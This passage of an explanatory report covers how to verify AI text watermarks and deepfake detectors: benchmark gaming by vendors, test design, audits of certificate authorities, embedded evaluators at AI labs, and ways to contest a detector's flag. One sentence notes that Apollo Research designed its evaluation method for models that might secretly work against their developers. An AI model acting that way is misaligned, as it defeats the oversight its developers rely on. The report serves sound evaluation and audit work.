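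The US Department of Justice intervened in NSS's case against AMTSO to warn that an overly broad antitrust exemption for standards bodies would harm consumers. In August 2019 the judge dismissed NSS's claims, partly because it had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, according to TechTarget. NSS dropped the case that December, without any court having decided whether advance notice helps vendors cheat, and closed in 2020.

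Telling vendors the test method is much less risky than telling them the samples, though. If a regulator announces that it will test text detectors on 400-token news articles in German, vendors can object to the design and perhaps improve their detectors' performance on German text. They can't do much harm with this knowledge unless they also learn which articles the regulator will submit, from which account, and when.

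### A threshold that changed after the test

Tests of voice detectors have already had some of the same problems. In 2024 the American public broadcaster NPR sent 84 clips of five to eight seconds to three companies. About half were real recordings of three NPR reporters, and the rest were clones of the same reporters speaking the same words. Pindrop's detector got all but three right. The detector from AI or Not got about half wrong, mostly by missing clones.

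The third, AI Voice Detector, gave each clip a probability of being AI-generated. Its chief executive told NPR that the company counted a clip as AI-generated if it scored 60% or more, which made 20 of the 84 verdicts wrong. After the interview, the company changed its website to call scores between 20% and 80% "inconclusive". Most of the scores stayed the same, but under the new rule the tool got five clips wrong and left 32 undecided.

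| Rule | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right, as a share of verdicts given | Right, as a share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 60% | 64 | 20 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| Two thresholds, at 20% and 80% | 47 | 5 | 32 | 90% | 56% |

The new rule is sensible, like Google's category for uncertain text, but it raised the apparent accuracy to 90% without improving the detector. The company removed a claim of more than 90% accuracy from its site and did not tell NPR why it had changed the thresholds.

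AI or Not released an updated model after NPR told it which company's software had made the voice clones. NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* reports that the update caught most of the clones but flagged more of the real voices. NPR had not set out to run a formal study, and 84 clips of three people can't establish an error rate. Still, once a vendor knows what was in a test, a second run on the same material is much weaker evidence.

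### The Podonos benchmark

In May 2026, Podonos, a start-up that evaluates voice AI, published a larger test, the *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. In it, Podonos complains that every vendor advertises accuracy of around 99%, measured on the vendor's own test set at its own threshold. The benchmark has 4,524 short English clips in six file formats, half of them real and half from about 25 voice generators. Podonos keeps the real-or-fake labels private. It scores each detector at its default threshold and reports the error rates and the share of clips the detector refused.

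By October the list had grown from eight systems to 28. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) give the full results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for the top-ranked vendor, but the figures come from Podonos.

| Selected system | Accuracy | Real clips flagged | Fakes missed | Who ran the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Vendor |
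| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | Vendor |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | Vendor |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% | Podonos |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | Vendor |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | Podonos |
| Reality Defender (refused 17.2% of clips) | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | Podonos |

Nine of the open-source detectors scored between 48% and 63%, while guessing would score 50%. A bank choosing a detector can learn a lot from this table. Without Podonos, it would have only the vendors' own figures.

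The test is easier to tune for than one might expect from its private labels. Podonos ran some commercial detectors itself at first. For every commercial system added since it stopped, the vendor has run the detector and sent in a file of answers. Podonos can check the answers but not whether the product that customers buy produced them, so a vendor could do what Qihoo did without building a special version. The three systems that Podonos ran came ninth, 17th and 18th among the 18 commercial entries. That doesn't show that anyone cheated, because those results are older and a vendor now sees its score before deciding whether to publish it, so weak products can stay off the list.

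A vendor could also work out the labels. The clips are public, and Podonos names the three public speech collections that supplied the real ones. Software could compare every clip with those collections and label the matches real and the rest fake. A detector may also benefit by accident if its developers trained it on the same recordings. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) audited 39 datasets in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* and found that many share their sources of real speech, which makes a test on a supposedly new dataset less informative.

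Vendors have also had months, perhaps longer, to study the same clips. DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025* (2025) has exactly 4,524 clips in the same six formats, so a buyer should ask Podonos whether the two sets overlap. The leader's error rate fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October. Detectors have probably improved a lot, but a buyer would need new clips to tell how much of the gain comes from familiarity with the old ones.

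### How vendors used the Podonos results

Resemble AI, a voice firm that has moved into detection, took first place in the May round of an audio deepfake detection benchmark and has promoted the result heavily. Ahmed (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*, called the test neutral and fairly described its limits, including that it covers only English. Two months later, in *Top 10 Deepfake Detection Tools for Enterprise Security in 2026*, Ahmed (2026) ranked Resemble first on his own list, largely because of the benchmark. He wrote that Pindrop did not appear in the results and that Aurigin AI had come second in both rounds. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which gives the full June results, lists Aurigin third and Pindrop fourth. These errors may be careless, but both left out a competitor that had done well.

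Resemble lost the lead to deetech.ai in September and was fourth in October. In November, Resemble AI's *Benchmarks for Deepfake Detection and Watermarking* (2026) still showed the August chart, in which Resemble led, though it gave the chart's date. In Aurigin's *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, Sennhauser wrote that the May results confirmed the company's lead in accuracy, although its 96.75% was second to Resemble's 98.05%. A buyer should look up the latest table instead of relying on any vendor's account of it.

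Resemble has also used Podonos's evaluation service to compare its own Chatterbox voice model with a competitor's before release, according to Podonos's website. Podonos's *Benchmarking Chatterbox Turbo* covers a second round of such tests. Ahmed's two articles on the benchmark don't mention this work. The tie gives Podonos a reason to want Resemble to do well, but nothing suggests that it changed the scores, and Podonos has since published two rounds in which Resemble lost.

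Some of the fakes in the test come from Chatterbox, Resemble's own model. Resemble knows that model better than anyone and watermarks its models' output by default, which may give its detector an advantage. If the 25 or so generators supplied equal shares, about 90 of the 2,262 fakes are Chatterbox clips. Even if the watermark helped Resemble's first detector catch all of them, leaving them out would raise its miss rate only from 1.4% to about 1.5%. So this advantage, if it existed, can't explain Resemble's lead in May.

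### Getting the detector and the samples

A regulator, university or laboratory that wants to test a watermark detector should start by getting it the way customers do. With a closed text detector, that means working through organisations the vendor has already approved. Several newspapers and universities could mix the test passages into their normal queries so the vendor can't identify them. A regulator should make sure the vendor's terms of use don't forbid this.

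The tester also needs marked text, and should generate it from ordinary paid accounts, because a vendor could apply a stronger watermark to output for an account it knows belongs to a tester. A dual vendor may also have kept copies of the marked samples, since its own system generated them, so its detector could look a passage up instead of reading the watermark. Antivirus companies lacked this possible advantage. There is no sign that any vendor does this, but using business accounts whose terms forbid the vendor from storing output would reduce the risk.

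The tester can check whether the vendor recognises tests, much as AV-TEST did when it renamed its tools. For example, the tester could split 1,000 marked passages at random and send 500 from an account in its own name and 500 through a newspaper. If the detector finds about 80% of marked passages, chance will seldom make the two results differ by more than five percentage points. A result of 90% for the known account and 80% for the newspaper would therefore need another explanation.

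Clean text should also be new to the vendor, because a detector could have a list of well-known texts never to flag. Universities hold many student essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most have never been online. These essays would make excellent clean samples, with the students' permission and the names removed.

Before the test begins, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from all the samples. Changing even one comma in them would change the hash. When the tester releases the samples afterwards, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody swapped difficult passages for easy ones. The vendor may keep copies of samples run through its detector, so the next round needs new ones.

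### Fixing the rules in advance

Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the threshold, how to treat inconclusive results and what score counts as a pass. Otherwise a vendor can move the threshold afterwards, as AI Voice Detector did. The tester should use the default threshold that customers get, because a detector with a good AUROC can still miss most fakes at that threshold, as Hive did in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues.

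The plan should also list the kinds of text to test. Many real documents are written partly by people and partly by AI, and a test that leaves them out will produce better results than everyday use.

| Text | Correct result for the watermark detector | What a school learns |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it without AI | Not flagged | How often it would wrongly suspect an honest student |
| A person wrote it and the vendor's model corrected the spelling | Either, since little of the text carries the mark | Whether students may safely use the model as a spelling checker |
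| A person wrote it and the vendor's model translated it | Flagged | How often a flag falls on someone's own ideas |
| The vendor's model wrote it and a person changed 10% or 25% of the words | Flagged | How much work it takes to escape |
| The vendor's model wrote it and another firm's model reworded it | Flagged, if any of the mark survives | Whether a determined cheat has anything to fear |
| Another firm's model wrote it | Not flagged | How much AI text this detector can't see |

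The vendor does not define a flag on the translated text as an error, so the tester should report each row separately instead of combining the rows into one accuracy figure.

The tester also needs to separate results by length and language. Collecting 800-token passages and submitting the first 200 tokens, the first 400 and then the whole passage gives results for three lengths without any extra writing. Each language needs its own texts, and their cost depends on how many clean samples the tester needs.

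### How many clean texts a test needs

If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of clean texts, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent clean texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if the detector flags none of the *n* texts, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

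Each false alarm raises the number of texts needed.

| Claimed false-positive rate | Clean texts needed with no false alarms | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The Podonos benchmark has 2,262 real clips. Neural Defend's detector flagged two or three of them, so its true false-positive rate on such clips could be about 0.3%, three times the 0.1% in the table. A rate of 0.3% is still very good, but it would give a bank with 100,000 genuine callers a day about 300 false alarms a day instead of 100.

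A test can fail to confirm a claim without disproving it. A detector whose actual false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1% will flag about three of 3,000 clean texts on average, with only a 5% chance of flagging none. Even a detector with a rate of 0.01% will flag at least one about a quarter of the time. Zero false alarms in 3,000 texts would support a claim of 0.1%, and seven or more would be strong evidence against it. One to six would be inconclusive, and the tester should collect more texts before passing or failing the vendor.

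The rule also assumes that the texts are independent. If 3,000 passages come from 30 writers, one writer's habits may cause a hundred errors or none, so a tester should take one passage each from as many people as possible.

Testing 3,000 clean texts in each of the EU's 24 official languages would require 72,000 texts. A smaller test could use 300 per language, or 7,200 in all. If the detector flags none, the false-positive rate is probably below 1% in each language and below about 0.04% across the whole collection. Any language with false alarms would then get a larger test. Testing 500 watermarked passages is enough to measure an 80% detection rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

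### Repeating the test and publishing the results

After the first test, the vendor knows roughly what to expect, so the tester should repeat it a few months later without notice, using new passages and different accounts. If the detection rate falls, the vendor may have relaxed after passing or tuned the product for the first round, or the new passages may be harder. To check whether the passages are harder, the tester can run a fixed reference detector in every round, such as the public SynthID-Text code applied to an open model, with fresh text generated from the same prompts. If the reference score falls by about as much as the vendor's, the new passages probably caused the drop.

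The tester should let the vendor read the draft, correct factual errors and add a reply, which might have saved NSS Labs and CrowdStrike two years in court. But the vendor should not be able to stop publication or choose which results appear. Podonos allows this. If a vendor publishes only the best of many attempts, some of that attempt's lead is likely to be luck. Researchers, some of them from Meta's competitor Cohere, reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tried 27 model variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 launch.

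Everything else should be public too, including the plan, the dates, the product versions, the score for every passage, and the passages themselves once the test is over and their writers agree. Other people can then try a different threshold or count the inconclusive results differently. A vendor that thinks the test was unfair can point to the passages it objects to.

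## What an auditor inside the firm must be able to see

A blind test can show that a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean German essays, but not whether the vendor uses a separate key for each customer or how much text the model writes with the watermark switched off. To learn that, an auditor has to go into the company, read its records and compare them with the running system. Other industries have long allowed such audits, and some firms passed them despite having serious problems.

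### Records that would settle each claim

| Question | Record to ask for | How to test the record |
|---|---|---|
| How many keys exist, and who holds them? | A list of all keys, a log of who created, copied or used them, and the code that picks a key for each request | Follow requests from several customers' accounts through the live system |
| When is marking switched off? | The settings for every model and platform since launch, with the share of prose and code left unmarked | Count marked and unmarked tokens in live output that the auditor selects |
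| How did the vendor set the threshold? | The calibration texts, their scores, every threshold considered and who approved the final one | Run the same texts through the detector that customers use |
| How often does the detector wrongly flag people? | Numbers of positive results by length and language, and all complaints with their outcomes | Ask some of the complainants and the organisations that ran the checks |
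| Does a positive result come from the watermark? | The detector's code and every database it can query | Submit marked text that the vendor has not stored |

The auditor has to define "key" before counting keys. Google's public SynthID-Text code takes a list of random whole numbers, one for each round of the tournament, and Google recommends using 20 to 30. A vendor could give all its customers the same first 25 numbers and vary the last five. The normal detector would still find the watermark, while anyone inside the company who knew a customer's last five numbers could search for that customer's text. A manager could still truthfully tell the auditor that all customers share the detection key.

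An auditor needs to see the rule for when the watermark switches off, because Anthropic's description is easy to misunderstand. Anthropic writes that after "2 + 2 =" the watermark "wouldn't be applied". This may only mean that the tournament has nothing to choose between, or that the software turns the watermark off whenever one word is likely enough. Nemecek and colleagues want vendors to publish any such cutoff, along with the share of each type of content that falls below it. Skipping tokens when the next word has a 99% probability would hardly weaken the watermark, but a 60% cutoff could leave little to detect in a factual news article. Anthropic also lists watermark support separately for its own products and for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so an auditor should check the settings on all of them.

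Calibration records can show how engineers chose the threshold, which an auditor can't tell from the final error rates. If engineers tried 20 thresholds on the same 1,000 texts and kept the one that looked best, the published error rates are probably too low.

Wrongful flags are the hardest to audit, partly because the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to delete a submitted text as soon as the check is finished. This protects people who check confidential documents, but it also leaves the vendor with no archive of past mistakes. The Code allows feedback from users who opt in, so a vendor could ask people who dispute a result for permission to keep the text. Complaints would still undercount the errors, because many people never learn that someone has checked their work. An auditor should take the error rate from a test and use the complaints to find kinds of text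 that the test left out.

The Code also lets signatories log what their systems generate, in addition to watermarking it, so a detector could look up a text in the log instead of reading its watermark. The Code requires detection results to show which technique they are based on, as far as technically feasible, and an auditor can check whether the stated technique is the one used.

### Certificate authorities and their auditors

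When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a file that ties its web address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority has signed the file after checking who controls the address. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any address. A careless authority in the Netherlands can therefore endanger people who use an email service in California.

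Certificate authorities pay outside auditors to examine them, usually every year, and browser makers require the reports. When an authority creates a root key, on which all its certificates depend, industry rules require that an auditor watch the process or that the authority film it. Vendors could create watermark keys the same way, which would establish when a key was created and who was in the room, but not what happened to it later.

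DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government, had passed its audits before an intruder broke in during the summer of 2011. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that was valid for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and kept quiet. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. The certificate he had received didn't match the browser's built-in list of keys for Google's sites. By then, about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, so someone had probably been reading many Iranians' email.

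The security company Fox-IT found that DigiNotar had unpatched web servers, no antivirus software, and certificate-issuing machines that an intruder could reach with a single weak password. An auditor who spent a day trying to break in would probably have found all this, but audits of certificate authorities mostly checked whether they had proper procedures and followed them. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the forum post, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

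Symantec was a far larger company, and its decline took longer. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued without Google's knowledge. Symantec called it an internal test, dismissed the employees responsible and reported 23 such test certificates. Google's engineers then found more in a few minutes by searching public records. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for existing websites and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

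In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found about a hundred more improper certificates in the same public records. Some came from partner companies that Symantec had allowed to check applicants on its behalf. Google concluded that Symantec had not supervised these partners properly and that the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of wrongly issued certificates at 127. Both figures could be right, because Google counted certificates whose checks nobody could vouch for and Symantec counted proven mistakes.

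By Google's count, Symantec had recently issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates, so rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the internet. Chrome phased them out by October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the buyer, so losing the browsers' trust did not ruin its shareholders.

Entrust, a certificate authority, lost the trust of browser makers in 2024 without a break-in. It had issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The flaw was trivial, but Entrust at first declined to revoke the certificates by the deadline. Certificate authorities have to explain their mistakes on a public forum run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and volunteers and browser staff there saw Entrust repeat promises it had made after earlier incidents. Google announced in June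 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that autumn, and Mozilla and Apple followed. Entrust had annual audits throughout. It later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

In each case the first warning came from someone other than the auditor, and the firm lost its place because browser makers could make its product worthless. Browser makers can also discipline auditors. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed serious faults at the Chinese certificate authority WoSign. Nobody has comparable power over a text detector, unless many universities and publishers agree to ignore its results.

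### Certificate Transparency, step by step

The public records in which Google and Ayer found Symantec's mistakes come from a system called Certificate Transparency. Google engineers designed it after the DigiNotar affair and published the specification in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to at least two public logs run by different organisations.
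2. Each log sends back a signed and dated promise to add the draft, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises into the finished certificate. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject ordinary web certificates that lack them.
4. Each log adds the entry to a list that can only grow. It computes a hash of every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single short code remains. Removing or changing an old entry would change that code.
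5. Website owners, or services they use, search the logs for certificates that they never ordered.

About 30 hashes are enough to check that an entry is in a log of a billion entries, without a copy of the whole log, because doubling the number of entries adds only one more hash. The log's operator could still try to show one version of the log to the public and another to a victim, so other computers compare the short codes that different people receive from the log.

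Public certificate logs don't prevent bad certificates, and they help only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, and Cloudflare offers alerts about such certificates, but it didn't notice them until others raised the matter in September 2025.

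Website owners can spot a false certificate in a public log because they know which certificates they ordered. A wrongly flagged student also knows the detector is wrong, but can't use such a log to prove it.

### Target, Trustwave and Delve

Card companies require large retailers to have an outside assessor check their security every year. The American retailer Target received its certificate in September 2013. Two months later, intruders entered its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took the details of 40 million payment cards. Target hired Verizon consultants within days of announcing the breach, and they found nothing in its network to stop an intruder from reaching every cash register. They also cracked 86% of the passwords they collected, according to a confidential report that the journalist Brian Krebs obtained.

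No one disputes the breach, the certificate or its date, but it is unsettled whether the assessor did poor work. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, which they named as Target's assessor, claiming that Trustwave had overlooked obvious weaknesses. Trustwave replied that it had never been in charge of Target's security or monitored its network. The banks soon dropped the case, so no court examined the audit.

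In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Investigators who search long enough can nearly always find some rule that a breached company had broken, so on this view no breach ever counts against the certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching explicit conditions to audit findings and withdrawing the findings automatically when the conditions no longer hold. For a watermark, the conditions could specify the detector version, the list of keys and the cutoff below which marking stops. If any of these changed in November, a buyer would know that a finding from September no longer applied.

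Delve, a start-up that sells software to prepare companies for security and privacy audits, faces a more serious accusation. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused it of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions before the auditors had examined anything. The author cited hundreds of leaked reports with almost identical wording. Delve denied faking anything and said that it provides templates, while independent auditors write and sign the final reports. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, parted ways with it in April.

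That split is a fact, but it doesn't prove the accusation, and neither does identical wording, since honest auditors use templates too. If the central charge is true, some of Delve's customers held certificates for checks nobody had made. An auditor of a watermark can guard against this by copying the settings directly from the servers that run the model, instead of accepting screenshots or a folder the vendor prepared.

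### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from the evaluator METR had started getting access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

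METR has six people at Anthropic. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes much tighter terms for six weeks of work starting in early December, and states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

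| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a separate brief for each assessor |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to an agreed scope; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information; for Transluce, intellectual property and anything else not public |
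| Delay | METR published a report in November one week after the work ended | OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

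The terms contain some real protections. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes four months of work by six people, stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of that work. Readers who know what the assessors could not see can at least judge how much to rely on their conclusions.

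METR's November report on Anthropic shows both what an insider can find and how little may reach the public. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

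In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version of the same document. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. A vendor could just as accurately advertise a false-positive rate "below 1%" when its own estimate was 0.97% with a wide margin of error, and only someone who had seen the internal figure would know how close to 1% it was.

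However, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from the answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her company is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.

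None of the published scopes mentions watermarks or detectors. OpenAI's pilot covers "safeguards", and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) uses the same word, but both documents are about dangerous models rather than student essays. METR's staff might have broad enough access at Anthropic to inspect the watermark keys, but they have more urgent work that few people would want them to put aside. A regulator that wants the keys audited will have to arrange that separately.

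An auditor could borrow the method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which asks evaluators to try to verify or disprove a company's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo designed it for models that might secretly work against their developers. The method would suit the claim "all our customers share one key" even better, because that claim has a definite answer.

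### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

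The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings and the messages. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who sends secrets to an outsider, even a friendly one, but it could also use such a rule to get rid of a critic. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. An audit agreement can reduce this fear by listing beforehand what staff may tell the auditor and by allowing private interviews. For a watermark audit, the agreement should name the engineers who manage the keys and set the threshold,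 because they are most likely to know if the records are incomplete.

### Checks that need less trust

Cryptography can reduce this reliance on auditors and employees. The most ambitious option is a watermark that anyone can read. Nemecek and colleagues point out that such schemes already exist, using a public key that lets people verify the mark but not forge it.

In a design that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues published in 2023, the model first writes a stretch of text normally. The vendor hashes that stretch and signs the hash with a private key. The signature is a string of ones and zeros, which the model hides in the text that follows. For each bit, the model writes a few tokens and hashes them, trying again until the result matches the bit, which takes two attempts on average. Anyone can check a text by hashing the first stretch, reading the hidden bits from the rest, and using the public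 key to test whether the signature matches the hash.

This kind of watermark could almost eliminate accidental false positives, because text that a person wrote would practically never contain a valid signature by chance. But it needs long passages. If a signature has 400 bits and the model hides one bit in every four tokens, the signature alone takes up 1,600 tokens, or about 1,200 words. The check also fails if someone edits much of the signed stretch, although error correction can repair some damage to the hidden bits. A public detector also makes the mark easier to remove by trial and error. A school that mainly wants to avoid false accusations might accept these drawbacks, but a regulator that wants to trace most AI text probably wouldn't.

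A vendor can commit to a set of keys without revealing them by publishing a hash of the complete list before using them. In a later dispute, an auditor or judge can look at the keys in private, recompute the hash and confirm that the vendor hasn't changed them. This stops the vendor from trying new keys until one matches by accident.

The vendor could avoid showing anyone the keys by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving the result of a calculation without revealing one of its inputs. The vendor could prove that the committed key gives a disputed essay a particular score, but this would take much more computing than an ordinary check.

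But neither the commitment nor the proof rules out a key that isn't on the list. An auditor could collect text from 59 randomly chosen accounts, and if all of it carried the committed mark, probably fewer than 5% of accounts would lack it. Some of that text could still carry a second, customer-specific mark, as in the example of the five varying numbers. Someone has to read the code running on the live system to rule that out.

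In a public log of verdicts modelled on Certificate Transparency, the vendor would record a hash of the text, the detector version, the score and the time of each check, in a list that can only grow. The vendor could not quietly alter an old result, and an auditor could see whether scores jumped after a change to the detector. The log would not show whether a verdict was correct. It would also be hard to search, because any edit to a text changes its hash. An outsider could confirm a guess about a short text by hashing the guess and looking for a match. The vendor could prevent this by adding a random number to each text before hashing it and giving that number only to the person who ran the check. Regulators would need to clarify whether the Code's privacy rules allow a vendor to keep even these hashes.

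The Code already requires vendors to provide, on request, a signed result that proves what the detector reported about a particular text on a particular day. The result has to identify the detector, but it doesn't have to include the score, the threshold or the detector version, which a person would need to challenge it. The file goes to whoever ran the check, which for text will usually be the university and not the student.

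### How a person could contest a flag

If a university accuses a student because of a result from Claude's detector, the student should first ask for the signed result and the exact text that the university submitted. Anyone can recompute the text's hash to check that it matches the result. A mismatch may only mean that somebody changed the formatting, but the result then doesn't apply to the text in front of the examiners.

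The next step is to establish what the flag means, because Claude also marks an essay that the student wrote and Claude only translated. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". An honest essay could also carry the mark if it includes a long quotation from a source that Claude wrote or translated. Checking the essay again without its quotations would show whether they caused the flag.

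A student who didn't use Claude needs to know the score, the threshold, the false-positive rate for texts of that length, and the number of checks. If the university tests ten sections of a thesis separately, each at a false-positive rate of 1%, a thesis written entirely by a human has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged at least once.

Testing other work that the student wrote in the same months is more useful than running the same text through the same detector again, which just repeats the calculation. Another university or a civil society group with detector access could do this, so neither the accuser nor the vendor would control the test. If nine other sections show no mark, chance becomes a more plausible explanation for the flag on the tenth, though a student who used Claude for only one section would get the same results. A second flag would count heavily against the student. Drafts,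 notes, a document's editing history and a conversation about the essay don't depend on the detector, and will often be better evidence than anything the vendor can provide.

The vendor may have changed its detector by the time of the hearing. Under the Code, a replacement must still read old marks, and a signatory that shuts down its own detector without a replacement must make it available to the authorities. But the Code doesn't require a vendor to keep the exact version that produced a disputed result, so a student should ask at once for that version to be kept.

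European data protection law may help too. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, it held that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of such decisions. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the material to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see. Both cases concerned credit scores, and a court might treat a watermark verdict differently because it is about a text rather than a person. If a court did treat it the same way, the vendor could not simply refuse to disclose how it had set its threshold.

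Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when the accused can't examine the system. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on Fujitsu's accounting software, Horizon, which showed money missing. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, but when former branch managers sued, the Post Office at first resisted handing it over. Many of them had told the truth for years but had no evidence to challenge the computer's figures.

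Nemecek and colleagues want a way to dispute a detector's verdict that doesn't depend on the vendor alone, and suggest giving accredited parties access to detector scores. A university doesn't have to wait for regulators to arrange this. Before it buys or uses a detector, it can decide never to punish anyone because of a flag alone. It can also have the contract name a second organisation that may rerun disputed texts through the detector, see the scores and calibration data, and give its findings to both the student and the university.

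## Putting a verification scheme together

A university can contract for a second opinion on its own disputed essays, but a regulator judging dozens of vendors needs a standing scheme that settles in advance who appoints the auditor, who pays, who checks that the auditor is competent, and who can dismiss one that isn't. Several such schemes have been proposed, and a few have started. Most were designed for dangerous models, so a regulator also has to check whether they cover watermarks and detectors.

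### Four levels of assurance

In the most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call for private auditors to check AI companies' safety and security claims against confidential information. They grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a vendor's claim that all its customers share one watermark key.

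| Level | What the auditor does | What this could mean for the keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and judges a particular system | Tests the detector and reads the vendor's description of its keys |
| 2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Reads the key logs and the code, and interviews the engineers |
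| 3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and procedures | Confirms independently that the servers run the code the auditor read |
| 4 | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Can rule out a hidden second key |

Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for every company whose models are within about a year of the state of the art. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. No auditor can therefore give a regulator certainty that a watermark can't identify customers, although a level 2 audit would be far better than the vendor's word.

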